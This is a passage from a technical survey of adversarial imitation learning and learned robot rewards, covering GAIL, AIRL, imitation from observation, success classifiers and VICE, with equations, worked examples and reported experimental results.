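Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid body. The experts were policies trained on each task's true cost function, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On most of the other hard tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, a task in which a simple arm reaches for a target.

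GAIL needs few demonstrations but many attempts at the task. It needed about as many as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost function, which would be a serious burden on a real robot. Ho and Ermon also set the entropy weight to zero on every task except Reacher, so in most of the experiments the objective did not reward variety for its own sake.

A close match guarantees performance close to the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) restates the standard bound. If the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures add up to $\epsilon$, the learner's expected discounted reward is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the expert's, for any true reward between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the learner loses at most 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The same objective stops the learner from improving on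 the expert. If the expert took a detour round the left of the bowl, a shorter path on the right earns little because the expert never went there.

### Why the discriminator is not a reusable reward

In theory, GAIL's discriminator can't be reused to train another robot, because when training fully succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the expert. At a perfect match, $D$ is 0.5 for every pair and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. Over episodes of a fixed length, every policy then gets the same total reward, as it would with the degenerate reward of zero.

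The reward also causes a problem when episodes can end early. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, every extra step adds to the total reward. If an episode ended as soon as the mug reached the coaster, a learner might get more reward by keeping the mug just short of it.

In practice, training stops before the policy matches the expert perfectly, so the final discriminator still scores some behaviour higher than other behaviour. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested whether these differences in score are useful. They ran GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and saved the discriminator every five rounds. Separately, they trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every stage of training. They then scored all of this data with each saved discriminator.

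The early discriminators were better at recognising clumsy running as the learner's. The final ones had lost this ability and gave the clumsy running a higher reward than the competent running. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data. By the end of training, the policy runs almost as well as the expert, and the discriminator has not been trained on clumsy running for a long time. A new policy starts out clumsy, so a final discriminator would give it the worst guidance at the beginning.

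### A discriminator that contains a cost

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to keep the cost. GAIL's network learns the comparison between expert and learner as a single quantity, so nobody can separate the expert's part from the learner's afterwards. But the learner's part need not be learned at all, because a program can usually compute how probable its own policy makes a trajectory. Finn and colleagues put this known probability $q(\tau)$ into the discriminator and use the maximum entropy model for the expert:

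$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}$$

The network now has to learn only the cost $c_\theta$ and the constant $Z$. The unknown dynamics cancel because they multiply the expert's and the learner's probabilities by the same factor.

If the policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, the denominators cancel too:

$$\log D(\tau) - \log(1-D(\tau)) = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log q(\tau) - \log Z$$

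While the policy trains, $\log Z$ stays fixed, and the average of $-\log q(\tau)$ is the entropy, so the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy, exactly as in guided cost learning. Finn and colleagues also prove that the value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's error is the importance-weighted estimate of the normalising constant, and that with this value, the cost gradient is the same as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Training an adversarial network of this form is therefore equivalent to guided cost learning.

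The maximum entropy model gives the two earlier trajectories, with costs 1 and 3, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the policy produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then $D$ is 0.52 for the first and 0.37 for the second, and the rewards are 0.10 and −0.52. The policy shifts towards the first trajectory until the probabilities reach 0.88 and 0.12. At that point, $D$ is 0.5 for both and the rewards are zero, as in GAIL, but we can still read the costs of 1 and 3 from the discriminator.

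The correspondence also bears on how varied the learner's behaviour will be. Behavioural cloning heavily penalises a policy for giving low probability to anything the expert did, so a policy too simple to represent all of the expert's behaviour also gives probability to actions in between that the expert never took. If the expert passes the bowl on either side, but the policy can only represent one direction with some spread around it, the cloned policy aims for the middle and hits the bowl. An adversarially trained policy tends to pick one side. Finn and colleagues accept this loss of diversity in exchange for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

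### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Finn and colleagues presented the theory but did not implement it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the method and found that it worked badly. On a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal.

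Their own method, AIRL, judges single steps:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the known probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is the function the network learns. The policy's reward is again $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

Suppose $e^f$ is 0.9 for pushing the mug left in some state, and the policy does this with probability 0.5. Then $D = 0.9/1.4 \approx 0.643$, and the reward is $\log 0.643 - \log 0.357 \approx 0.588$. This is positive, so the policy pushes left more often. When the probability reaches 0.9, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero, but $f$ is not zero. It is $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for pushing left and, if the expert pushes right the other 10 per cent of the time, $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for pushing right.

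This reward is still disappointing. Once the learned policy matches the expert, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This is the same reward for copying the expert that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when $v$ is zero. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled because it mixes what the expert wanted with how the original environment worked.

### Separating the goal from the route

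The entanglement comes from *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, without changing which policy is best. Over an endless trajectory, with $\Phi$ bounded, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

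The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control.

The terms stop cancelling if the reward is tied to an action that now leads elsewhere, as with the slippery table earlier. Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.5 where the mug is now and 0.8 a little further left, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the network stores the resulting bonus of about 0.29 as a reward for pushing left, the robot still receives it when the same push sends the mug onto the floor.

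AIRL's remedy is to split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward network $g$ depends only on the state, not the action. The shaping network $h$ absorbs the terms that reflect future prospects. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

To see why the parts end up in the right places, suppose that the true reward is $r(s)$ and that each action has a certain outcome. With the temperature set to 1, Cao and colleagues' formula then becomes

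$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of a state. Training makes $f$ equal to the left-hand side, and the right-hand side has the same form as the split. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ then equals $r$ and $h$ equals $V$, each up to an added constant. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, the expert's policy fixed 300 of the reward's 400 numbers. A state-only reward has just 100 numbers, so the policy can supply enough information.

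The proof requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the dynamics be deterministic, that the expert be optimal under the maximum entropy objective, and that training reach its optimum. It also requires that chains of links join all states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. A machine that loads on every even step and cuts on every odd step breaks this last condition. Raising the reward of all loading states and lowering that of all cutting states would change every policy's total reward by the same amount. Letting the machine wait in any state would satisfy the condition.

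Fu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. But many things people care about are not properties of a state. A state-only reward cannot penalise a violent push of the mug unless the state includes the mug's speed or the force on it. Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict for general use.

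### Does the reward survive a change of environment?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. They then changed the dynamics and trained a new policy on the learned reward, and this policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new policy was barely better than random.

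They then ran two larger tests. In each, they learned a reward in one environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the learned reward without further demonstrations.

In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, the only way round the wall was on the left. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that the point had to go round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that included actions drew the point back to the old path, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, used in the new maze without retraining, scored −29.9. The trajectory-based method of Finn and colleagues scored −40.2 with actions in the reward and −41.8 without them.

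In the second test, the ant learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What controlled the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the trajectory-based method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
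| New policy trained on the trajectory-based method's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The original ant ran sideways. With AIRL's reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. This is good evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can lead a learner to its own solution. However, the disabled ant scored only about 41 per cent as much as a policy trained on the true reward.

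The baselines make AIRL look a little better than it should. The trajectory-based method had already done badly in the original environments, so its failure here is no surprise, and GAIL's policy was not retrained on the new body. The most informative comparison is with the state-action version of AIRL, which also failed on both tasks. This suggests that AIRL succeeded because its reward was restricted to states.

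Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations in the original environments, ordinary AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. On HalfCheetah, however, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

Luo and colleagues later tried changing gravity instead. They learned rewards for four simulated robots in normal gravity, then trained new policies while gravity varied between about half and nearly twice Earth's. As each policy trained, they checked whether the learned reward and the true reward agreed on which of two successive versions was better, which would happen about half the time by chance.

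| Source of the reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's final discriminator | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

AIRL's reward was nearly useless here, and on two of the robots it did worse than GAIL's discriminator. Luo and colleagues' method lets the reward depend on actions. It compresses the state and action into a code that carries as little information as possible about the next state, so the discriminator has little information from which to build a shaping term. It also averages discriminators saved during training to counter forgetting. Policies trained on this reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

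These figures come from the method's inventors, with as few as three runs for some baselines. Each reward was also scored on the policies it had produced, so the methods were not tested on the same policies. The method is also sensitive to how strongly it compresses. With too little compression, the reward fails to transfer, and with too much, it loses useful information. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that a state-only reward is enough for transfer in practice. AIRL's proof assumes a perfectly trained discriminator, and the forgetting that Luo and colleagues found in GAIL could also affect AIRL.

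The learner can drop the parts of the expert's behaviour that the environment forced on the expert, but it keeps habits that neither the environment nor the task explains. In the maze, the wall forced the detour to the left, so the learned reward didn't have to account for it. On the table, both sides of the bowl are equally good, so a maximum entropy expert who only wanted the mug on the coaster would sometimes go right. If the demonstrations always go left, AIRL can explain this only by giving some reward to positions on the left, and a new policy trained on that reward would also favour the left.

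### Imitation from observation

GAIL and AIRL both need the expert's actions, which a video of a person doesn't contain. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) removes this requirement by giving the discriminator pairs of successive states $(s, s')$ instead of states and actions. The rest of the training loop is the same as GAIL's. At a perfect match, the learner makes each state transition as often as the expert does, though possibly with different actions.

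The discriminator needs pairs of states because single states do not show the order in which they occurred. If the state records only the positions of the limbs, a robot walking backwards can pass through the same states as one walking forwards. Similarly, Torabi and colleagues give the discriminator three consecutive frames when it works from images, because one frame does not show how fast anything is moving.

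In simulated tasks with low-dimensional states, their method performed about as well as GAIL, although GAIL had access to the expert's actions. In most tasks, it also did much better than two earlier methods that learn without actions. The first guesses the missing actions with a learned model and then trains the learner to copy them. It worked well for keeping a double pendulum upright but failed at swinging a pendulum up, probably because its errors compounded. The second rewards the learner for being close to the demonstration at each moment, so the learner must match the expert's timing. That is needlessly strict for balancing and works badly for walking, which repeats the same states.

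The method did not reach the expert's level from images alone, but it matched a policy that TRPO had trained from images with access to the true reward. The remaining gap may therefore come from the difficulty of working from images rather than from the missing actions.

Matching transitions assumes that the learner can make the same transitions as the expert. Burnwal and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that this assumption may fail even for two robots of the same model, because a weak battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor changes how they move. Methods for such cases match only how often each state occurs. The learner then has more freedom in how it moves between states, but the demonstrations still have to show the states along the way. VICE, which reuses AIRL's algorithm on success states, has to learn without these intermediate states, because a success example such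 as a photograph of a mug on a coaster shows only the end result.

Matching states alone can also miss behavior that determines the reward. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player cooperative game whose reward depends on how the players move between three states. Both experts always choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A pair of learners who always choose different actions can visit all three states exactly as often as the experts, yet earn −1 per step. A discriminator given only single states could not distinguish the two pairs.

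With several players, even a perfect match of the experts' states and actions may not be enough. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. If the experts visit every state, learners who match their states and actions exactly recover the equilibrium. If some states never occur in the demonstrations, matching doesn't determine how to act there, and another player may gain by moving the game into one of them. For example, a driving policy that perfectly copies polite drivers may not respond sensibly to a driver who cuts in.

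## Training a reward from success states: classifiers and variational inverse control with events

If the examples show only the finished job, the simplest approach is to train a classifier to recognise it, then reward the robot for reaching states that the classifier scores highly.

### A classifier as the reward

Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, sets out the procedure in three steps:

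1. Collect states in which the task is done and states in which it isn't.
2. Train a classifier on both sets, so that it outputs a probability of success $g(s)$ for any state $s$.
3. Run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

Singh and colleagues use the logarithm, $\log g(s)$, as the reward. A score of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6 per step, a score of 0.5 gives −0.7, and a score of 0.99 gives −0.01. The logarithm magnifies small improvements in the score when the robot is far from success. Moving the mug from a position that scores 0.001 to one that scores 0.01 raises the reward by 2.3 per step, whereas the plain probability would rise by only 0.009. If the scores climb gradually as the mug nears the coaster, the robot gets some guidance before it has ever succeeded.

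In the first step, the person has to supply examples of failure as well as photographs of success, and there are far more ways to fail than to succeed. The mug can be elsewhere on the table, on its side or on the floor, and the arm can be in any position in each case.

### False successes

Training pushes the policy toward states that the classifier mistakes for successes. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. By the end of training, the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The robot had moved its arm into an unusual position that did not appear among the failures in the training data.

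This problem barely shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. A classifier that wrongly labels one in a thousand unfamiliar states as a success would still be 99.9 per cent accurate on randomly chosen images of failures. But a robot that passes through 10,000 such states would encounter about ten errors, and if one of them is easier to reach than the coaster, reinforcement learning will train the robot to go there and stay.

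Adding more examples of failure to the training data helps, but Singh and colleagues argue that only a set covering the whole state space would prevent the problem entirely. Their fixed classifier failed in every trial of all three real-robot tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. It did a little better in simulation, where it succeeded in some of the five runs of a pushing task.

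Researchers still use success classifiers. *PAKT* (2026) trains one for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and fitting a memory module, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. The threshold stops the robot from optimizing for tiny differences in score, but a failure that the classifier scores at 0.9 still gets the full reward.

General reward models, which score camera images of many tasks, also produce false successes. *Robometer* (2026) found that the model from *RoboReward* (2026) often gave a top score of five out of five when a robot in a cluttered scene handled something other than the bowl it was supposed to move.

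*CriticHack* (2026) tested the effect of training a policy on such a reward. In a drawer-opening task, the initial policy succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and acted on the wrong object 14.1 per cent of the time. Both rates rose in all five training runs that used Robometer's model as the reward. In five runs that used the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose at least as much and the rate of wrong-object failures did not change. The rise in wrong-object failures is harder to notice than the robot arm in a peculiar position, because anyone who checked only the success rate would conclude that training had gone well.

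### Replacing the reward with an event

VICE deals with false successes by retraining the classifier as the policy learns. Its theory begins somewhere else, with the question of what a success probability means over a whole episode. In the VICE paper, Fu and colleagues replace the reward with an *event*, something that either happens or doesn't at each step, such as the mug being on the coaster. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the event happens at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The *event probability* $p(y_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$ takes the place of the reward function, and the designer chooses one of three *queries*:

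- ALL: the event happens at every step.
- AT: the event happens at one chosen step, $t^*$.
- ANY: the event happens at least once.

To turn a query into a policy, we suppose that a robot picks its actions at random and ask which action it probably took, given that the query came true. If one push leads to success 60 per cent of the time and the only other push 20 per cent, then by Bayes' rule a robot that succeeded took the first push with probability 0.75. The policy uses these probabilities to choose its actions.

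The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the rest of the episode satisfies the query, if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts at random afterwards. With $|A|$ available actions, the value of a state and the policy are

$$V_t(s) = \log\Big[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)\Big], \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

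The queries differ only in how they compute $Q_t$. Write $p$ for the event probability in the current state under the current action, and $s'$ for the next state. For ALL, the event has to happen now and at every later step:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \log p + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

For AT, nothing counts until the chosen step:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V_{t+1}(s')\big] \;\text{ if } t < t^*, \qquad Q_{t^*}(s,a) = \log p$$

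For ANY, the event can happen now, or it can fail to happen now and happen later:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \log\Big[\,p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big]$$

At the last step there is no future. ALL then sets the future probability to one, and ANY sets it to zero.

### Why the choice of query matters

Suppose the robot can take one of two paths, each three steps long. On the first, the mug stays half on the coaster, and the event probability is 0.5 at every step. On the second, the mug crosses the table and ends up squarely on the coaster, with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95.

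| Query | Half on the coaster throughout | Across the table, then on the coaster | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | First |
| AT the third step | 0.5 | 0.95 | Second |
| ANY | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.96 | Second |

ALL gives a half-finished job the higher score because it multiplies in the low probabilities from the steps along the way. These matter less in longer episodes. If both paths last ten steps, with the mug staying where it is after the third, ALL gives 0.001 for the first path and 0.0066 for the second, so the finished job now scores higher. The length of the episode is therefore part of the specification.

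The strength of the preference also differs. A robot following the three-step ALL policy takes the first path 93 per cent of the time. Under ANY, the two probabilities are so close that it takes the second path only 52 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success makes better actions more likely, but doesn't guarantee that the robot takes the best one.

Fu and colleagues compared ALL and ANY on a simulated robot throwing a block to a target. The ANY policy threw the block through the target and past it, while the ALL policy made a short toss that left the block lying nearby. The block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL, but its average distance over the episode was nearly the same (0.61 and 0.59). If the task were to put a mug on a coaster, the ANY policy's behaviour would be a failure even though it satisfies the query, because the mug would slide across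 the coaster and off the table.

### Conditioning on luck

Exact conditioning is more complicated when actions have random outcomes. The episodes in which the mug reached the coaster will have had fewer unlucky slips than usual, and a robot can't reproduce that good luck by copying the actions from those episodes.

The "variational" in VICE's name refers to an approximation that leaves the real dynamics alone and adjusts only the policy. For the ALL query, the policy then maximises

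$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log p(y_t = 1 \mid s_t,a_t) + H_{\pi}(s_t)\big]$$

This is the maximum entropy objective at temperature 1, with the logarithm of the event probability as the reward.

The approximation makes the robot cautious. Suppose a safe push leads to a position from which success has probability 0.5. A risky push leads to a position with probability 0.9 six times in ten, and to one with probability 0.01 the other four times. The risky push is slightly more likely to succeed, at 54 per cent. But the objective averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so the safe push scores higher, at −0.69 against −1.91. With deterministic dynamics, averaging the logarithms and averaging the probabilities favour the same push.

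### Inverse reinforcement learning as the ALL query

The ALL query also explains how VICE relates to inverse reinforcement learning. With deterministic dynamics and actions that are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, given that the event happened at every step, is

$$p(\tau \mid y_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t = 1 \mid s_t,a_t) = \exp\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t = 1 \mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

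This is the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with a cost equal to minus the sum of the log event probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore treats each demonstration as an episode in which the event happened at every step. The event is closer to "the expert is doing the right thing now" than to "the mug is on the coaster", because the mug is elsewhere for most of the demonstration. The older methods need whole trajectories because learning when the expert is doing the right thing takes data from every step.

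A photograph of success shows only that the event happened at one step. AT and ANY fit this kind of data because neither requires the mug to have been on the coaster at every step.

### How VICE learns the event probability

The learner has examples drawn from $p(s,a \mid y=1)$, the states and actions at moments of success, and has to work out $p(y=1 \mid s,a)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_\theta(s,a \mid y=1) = \frac{p_\theta(y=1 \mid s,a)\,p(s,a)}{\sum_{s',a'} p_\theta(y=1 \mid s',a')\,p(s',a')}$$

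where $p(s,a)$ is how common the pair is before anyone knows whether the event happened, and $\theta$ again stands for the adjustable numbers. Maximising the probability of the examples gives the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\Big[\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y=1 \mid s,a)}{\partial\theta}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(s,a \mid y=1)}\Big[\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y=1 \mid s,a)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

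The first term raises the event probability at the examples, and the second lowers it at the states and actions where the current model predicts success. The learner can sample these states and actions by running a policy it has trained to make the event happen. The negative examples therefore come from the robot's own attempts, so the person no longer has to collect failures.

In practice, VICE uses AIRL's adversarial training with different data. It repeats four steps:

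1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator $D$ by logistic regression to tell the success examples from these recordings.
3. Set the reward to $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
4. Improve the policy under the chosen query. The original work used TRPO, as GAIL did.

Once the policy spends much of its time with the robot's arm in the peculiar position described earlier, that position fills the recordings but never appears in the success examples. The discriminator then scores it lower, which lowers the reward, and the policy has to find another way to earn reward. Singh reports that the probabilities VICE learned for the pushing task rose and fell with actual success.

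Adding the policy's states as negatives removes only the errors that are visible in the images, so Stanford's slides go too far in concluding that the classifier can't be exploited. Suppose a camera looks straight down and the robot holds the mug a few centimetres above the coaster. If this image is practically identical to a photograph of success, no amount of retraining can separate the two, and the false success remains.

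A reviewer of Fu and colleagues' paper noticed that its theory and algorithm appear to use different rewards. The reward is the logarithm of one probability in the theory, but the difference between two logarithms in the algorithm. AIRL's discriminator resolves the mismatch because it reduces that difference to $f - \log\pi$, where $f$ plays the role of the log event probability and $-\log\pi$ supplies the entropy. An ordinary discriminator would not resolve it, because it does not contain the policy.

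Even with AIRL's form, $f$ can be greater than zero, so it is not always a valid log probability. Under ALL, an added constant does not matter when episodes have a fixed length, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But ANY requires valid probabilities, because its backup uses both $p$ and $1-p$.

### The missing actions

The original algorithm also required the action that accompanied each success state, because the discriminator's policy term $\pi(a \mid s)$ depends on the action even if $f$ depends only on the state. Singh and colleagues point out that this is unnatural for a person supplying photographs, which contain no motor commands.

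Singh and colleagues address this by drawing an action from the robot's current policy whenever the discriminator needs one for a success example. The success examples and the policy's own samples then both use the policy's actions, so the discriminator has to tell them apart mainly by their states. They argue that this doesn't change the final solution, because the policy's actions match the expert's by the end of training.

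The second change lets the learner reuse its stored experience instead of discarding it after every update. The original method needed millions of steps, which is impractical on a real robot. With both changes, training took between one and four hours.

### What VICE achieved

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: moving through a maze, walking a four-legged ant to a target, and pushing an object to a target with an arm. They compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true binary reward, which indicates at every step whether the event has happened.

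VICE finished closer to the targets than the fixed classifier did. After 1,000 rounds of training on the pusher task, the fixed classifier's policy had maximized its log-probability reward without getting the object to the target, while VICE's policy pushed the object there. A policy could also learn the task from the true binary reward, but it needed many more attempts and would require someone to label every state the robot visits.

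Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage of VICE's learned reward over the true reward to shaping, meaning that the learned reward also rises as the robot gets closer to success. The true reward is the same for a mug one centimetre from the coaster as for a mug at the far end of the table, so it gives the robot no guidance until the robot succeeds by accident.

The results on a real robot varied more between tasks. Singh and colleagues report that VICE usually uses around 50,000 success examples when it works from images, but they gave it only 80 per task. Their version draped the cloth in every trial and shelved the book in 60 per cent of trials, but never got the mug onto the coaster. The fixed classifier failed at all three tasks. They then improved on VICE by also asking a person to label a few of the robot's states.

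Stanford's slides describe a later experiment with a related method, by Sharma, Ahmed, Ahmad and Finn (2023). The final states of 50 demonstrations served as success examples, and the policy trained on the resulting classifier succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for direct imitation of the same demonstrations. The experiment mixed the two approaches, because the robot also started with the demonstrations in its stored experience and so did not have to find its first success alone.

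### When the learned reward gives no guidance

VICE's objective does not require the scores to rise smoothly towards the goal. Early in training, the robot's states may be so different from the success examples that the discriminator can separate them perfectly. It can then put the boundary anywhere between the two sets and give every state the robot has visited a score near zero. In that case the learned reward is no more informative than a binary one.

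In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested classifier-based rewards in a simple maze, with the start in one corner and the success examples in the opposite one. A classifier trained to convergence gave no useful signal between the two corners. Standard ways of smoothing it, such as early stopping, produced reward gradients that led to dead ends. When they ran VICE in a maze, the learned reward favoured positions that were close to the goal in straight-line distance, and the agent got stuck behind a wall.

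Singh and colleagues got better results with a smoothing method called *mixup*. It blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure gets the label 0.7. The classifier's output then changes more gradually between the two kinds of image. This helped on their tabletop tasks, where being nearer the goal in the image often means progress. In a maze, however, the agent sometimes has to move away from the goal to reach it. VICE's shaping therefore depends on which states the network represents as similar, and it is unreliable for tasks that involve a detour.

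Results with more recent reward models also show that a learned reward does not automatically provide good shaping. In *RoboReward*, policies trained on learned progress rewards did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned success reward did significantly worse. But a model needs more than photographs of final states to learn what progress looks like.

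### When the robot's successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the robot visits as a negative. This causes no trouble while the robot is failing, but once it starts to succeed, some of the negatives show a mug sitting properly on a coaster, and the discriminator learns to give those images lower scores.

When GAIL's formula for the best discriminator is applied to states alone, a state's score is its share of the success examples divided by the sum of that share and its share of the policy's visits. The score is therefore at least 0.5 only if the state's share of the visits is no larger than its share of the examples. Stanford's slides omit this condition when they state that the classifier will output at least 0.5 for successful states if each training batch contains equal numbers of examples and visited states.

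Suppose the person takes the same number of photographs of the mug in each of ten positions on the coaster. The robot has learned to reach one of these positions and spends 40 per cent of its time there.

| State | Share of examples | Share of visits | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the robot has learned | 10% | 40% | 0.2 |
| The other nine positions together | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| Mug not on the coaster | 0% | 60% | 0 |
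| All ten positions, if the classifier cannot tell them apart | 100% | 40% | 0.71 |

The reassurance holds in the last row. If the classifier gives every success the same score, that score can't fall below 0.5, because successes make up all of the examples and at most all of the visits. But a classifier that can tell the positions apart gives the robot's one reliable success a score of 0.2, so VICE's reward for it, ignoring the actions, is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.8 \approx -1.39$.

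In this idealised case the robot still has no reason to leave the coaster, since everywhere else scores zero. But it has a reason to spread its successes over all ten positions, because this form of the objective favours matching the examples. That would waste effort if the person varied the photographs only to show that the position doesn't matter. This form of the objective also makes the reward depend on how the person gathered the examples.

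The low score becomes more dangerous once the classifier has to guess about unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues use a cautious classifier, which tries each label on a state and measures how well the model can fit it. When every state has its own independent estimate, they prove that the resulting success probability is

$$\frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2}$$

where $G(s)$ counts the state's appearances in the examples and $N(s)$ counts the robot's visits. With 100 examples and 100 visits, the learned position has $G = 10$ and $N = 40$ and scores 0.21. A state that nobody has ever seen scores 0.5. The formula is meant to reward exploration, and early in training it should. Taken literally here, it would also draw the robot away from a task it has already learned. A neural network that generalises well may give the unseen state a lower score, but the formula does not guarantee this.

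### Keeping successes out of the negatives

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much these mislabelled successes harm training. They trained agents to follow written instructions, such as going to a yellow key, in a simulated grid world. As a diagnostic, they used the environment's true reward, which the agent never received, to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negatives. This cut the number of samples needed by at least a factor of ten, while ordinary GAIL solved none of the four levels they tried.

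Their discriminator compared whole trajectories with demonstrations, so the factor of ten may not carry over to VICE, but the mechanism does. As the agent improves, the discriminator has fewer real failures to learn from and instead learns accidental differences between the two sets of data. With images, one such difference might be the lighting on the day the person photographed the success states.

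Removing successes with the true reward is no solution for someone who lacks that reward. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, instead treat the robot's states as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. If $R^0$ is the average penalty for failing to label data as failures, then

$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(\text{robot's states}) - \eta\,R^0(\text{success examples})$$

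The right-hand side can be computed without labelled failures. The learner computes the penalty on everything the robot did and subtracts the part expected from the robot's successes. A large network can overfit this difference and make it negative, even though the true penalty cannot be negative, so Xu and Denil limit how far it can fall. They report large improvements over GAIL on a standard benchmark and two simulated manipulation tasks with image inputs.

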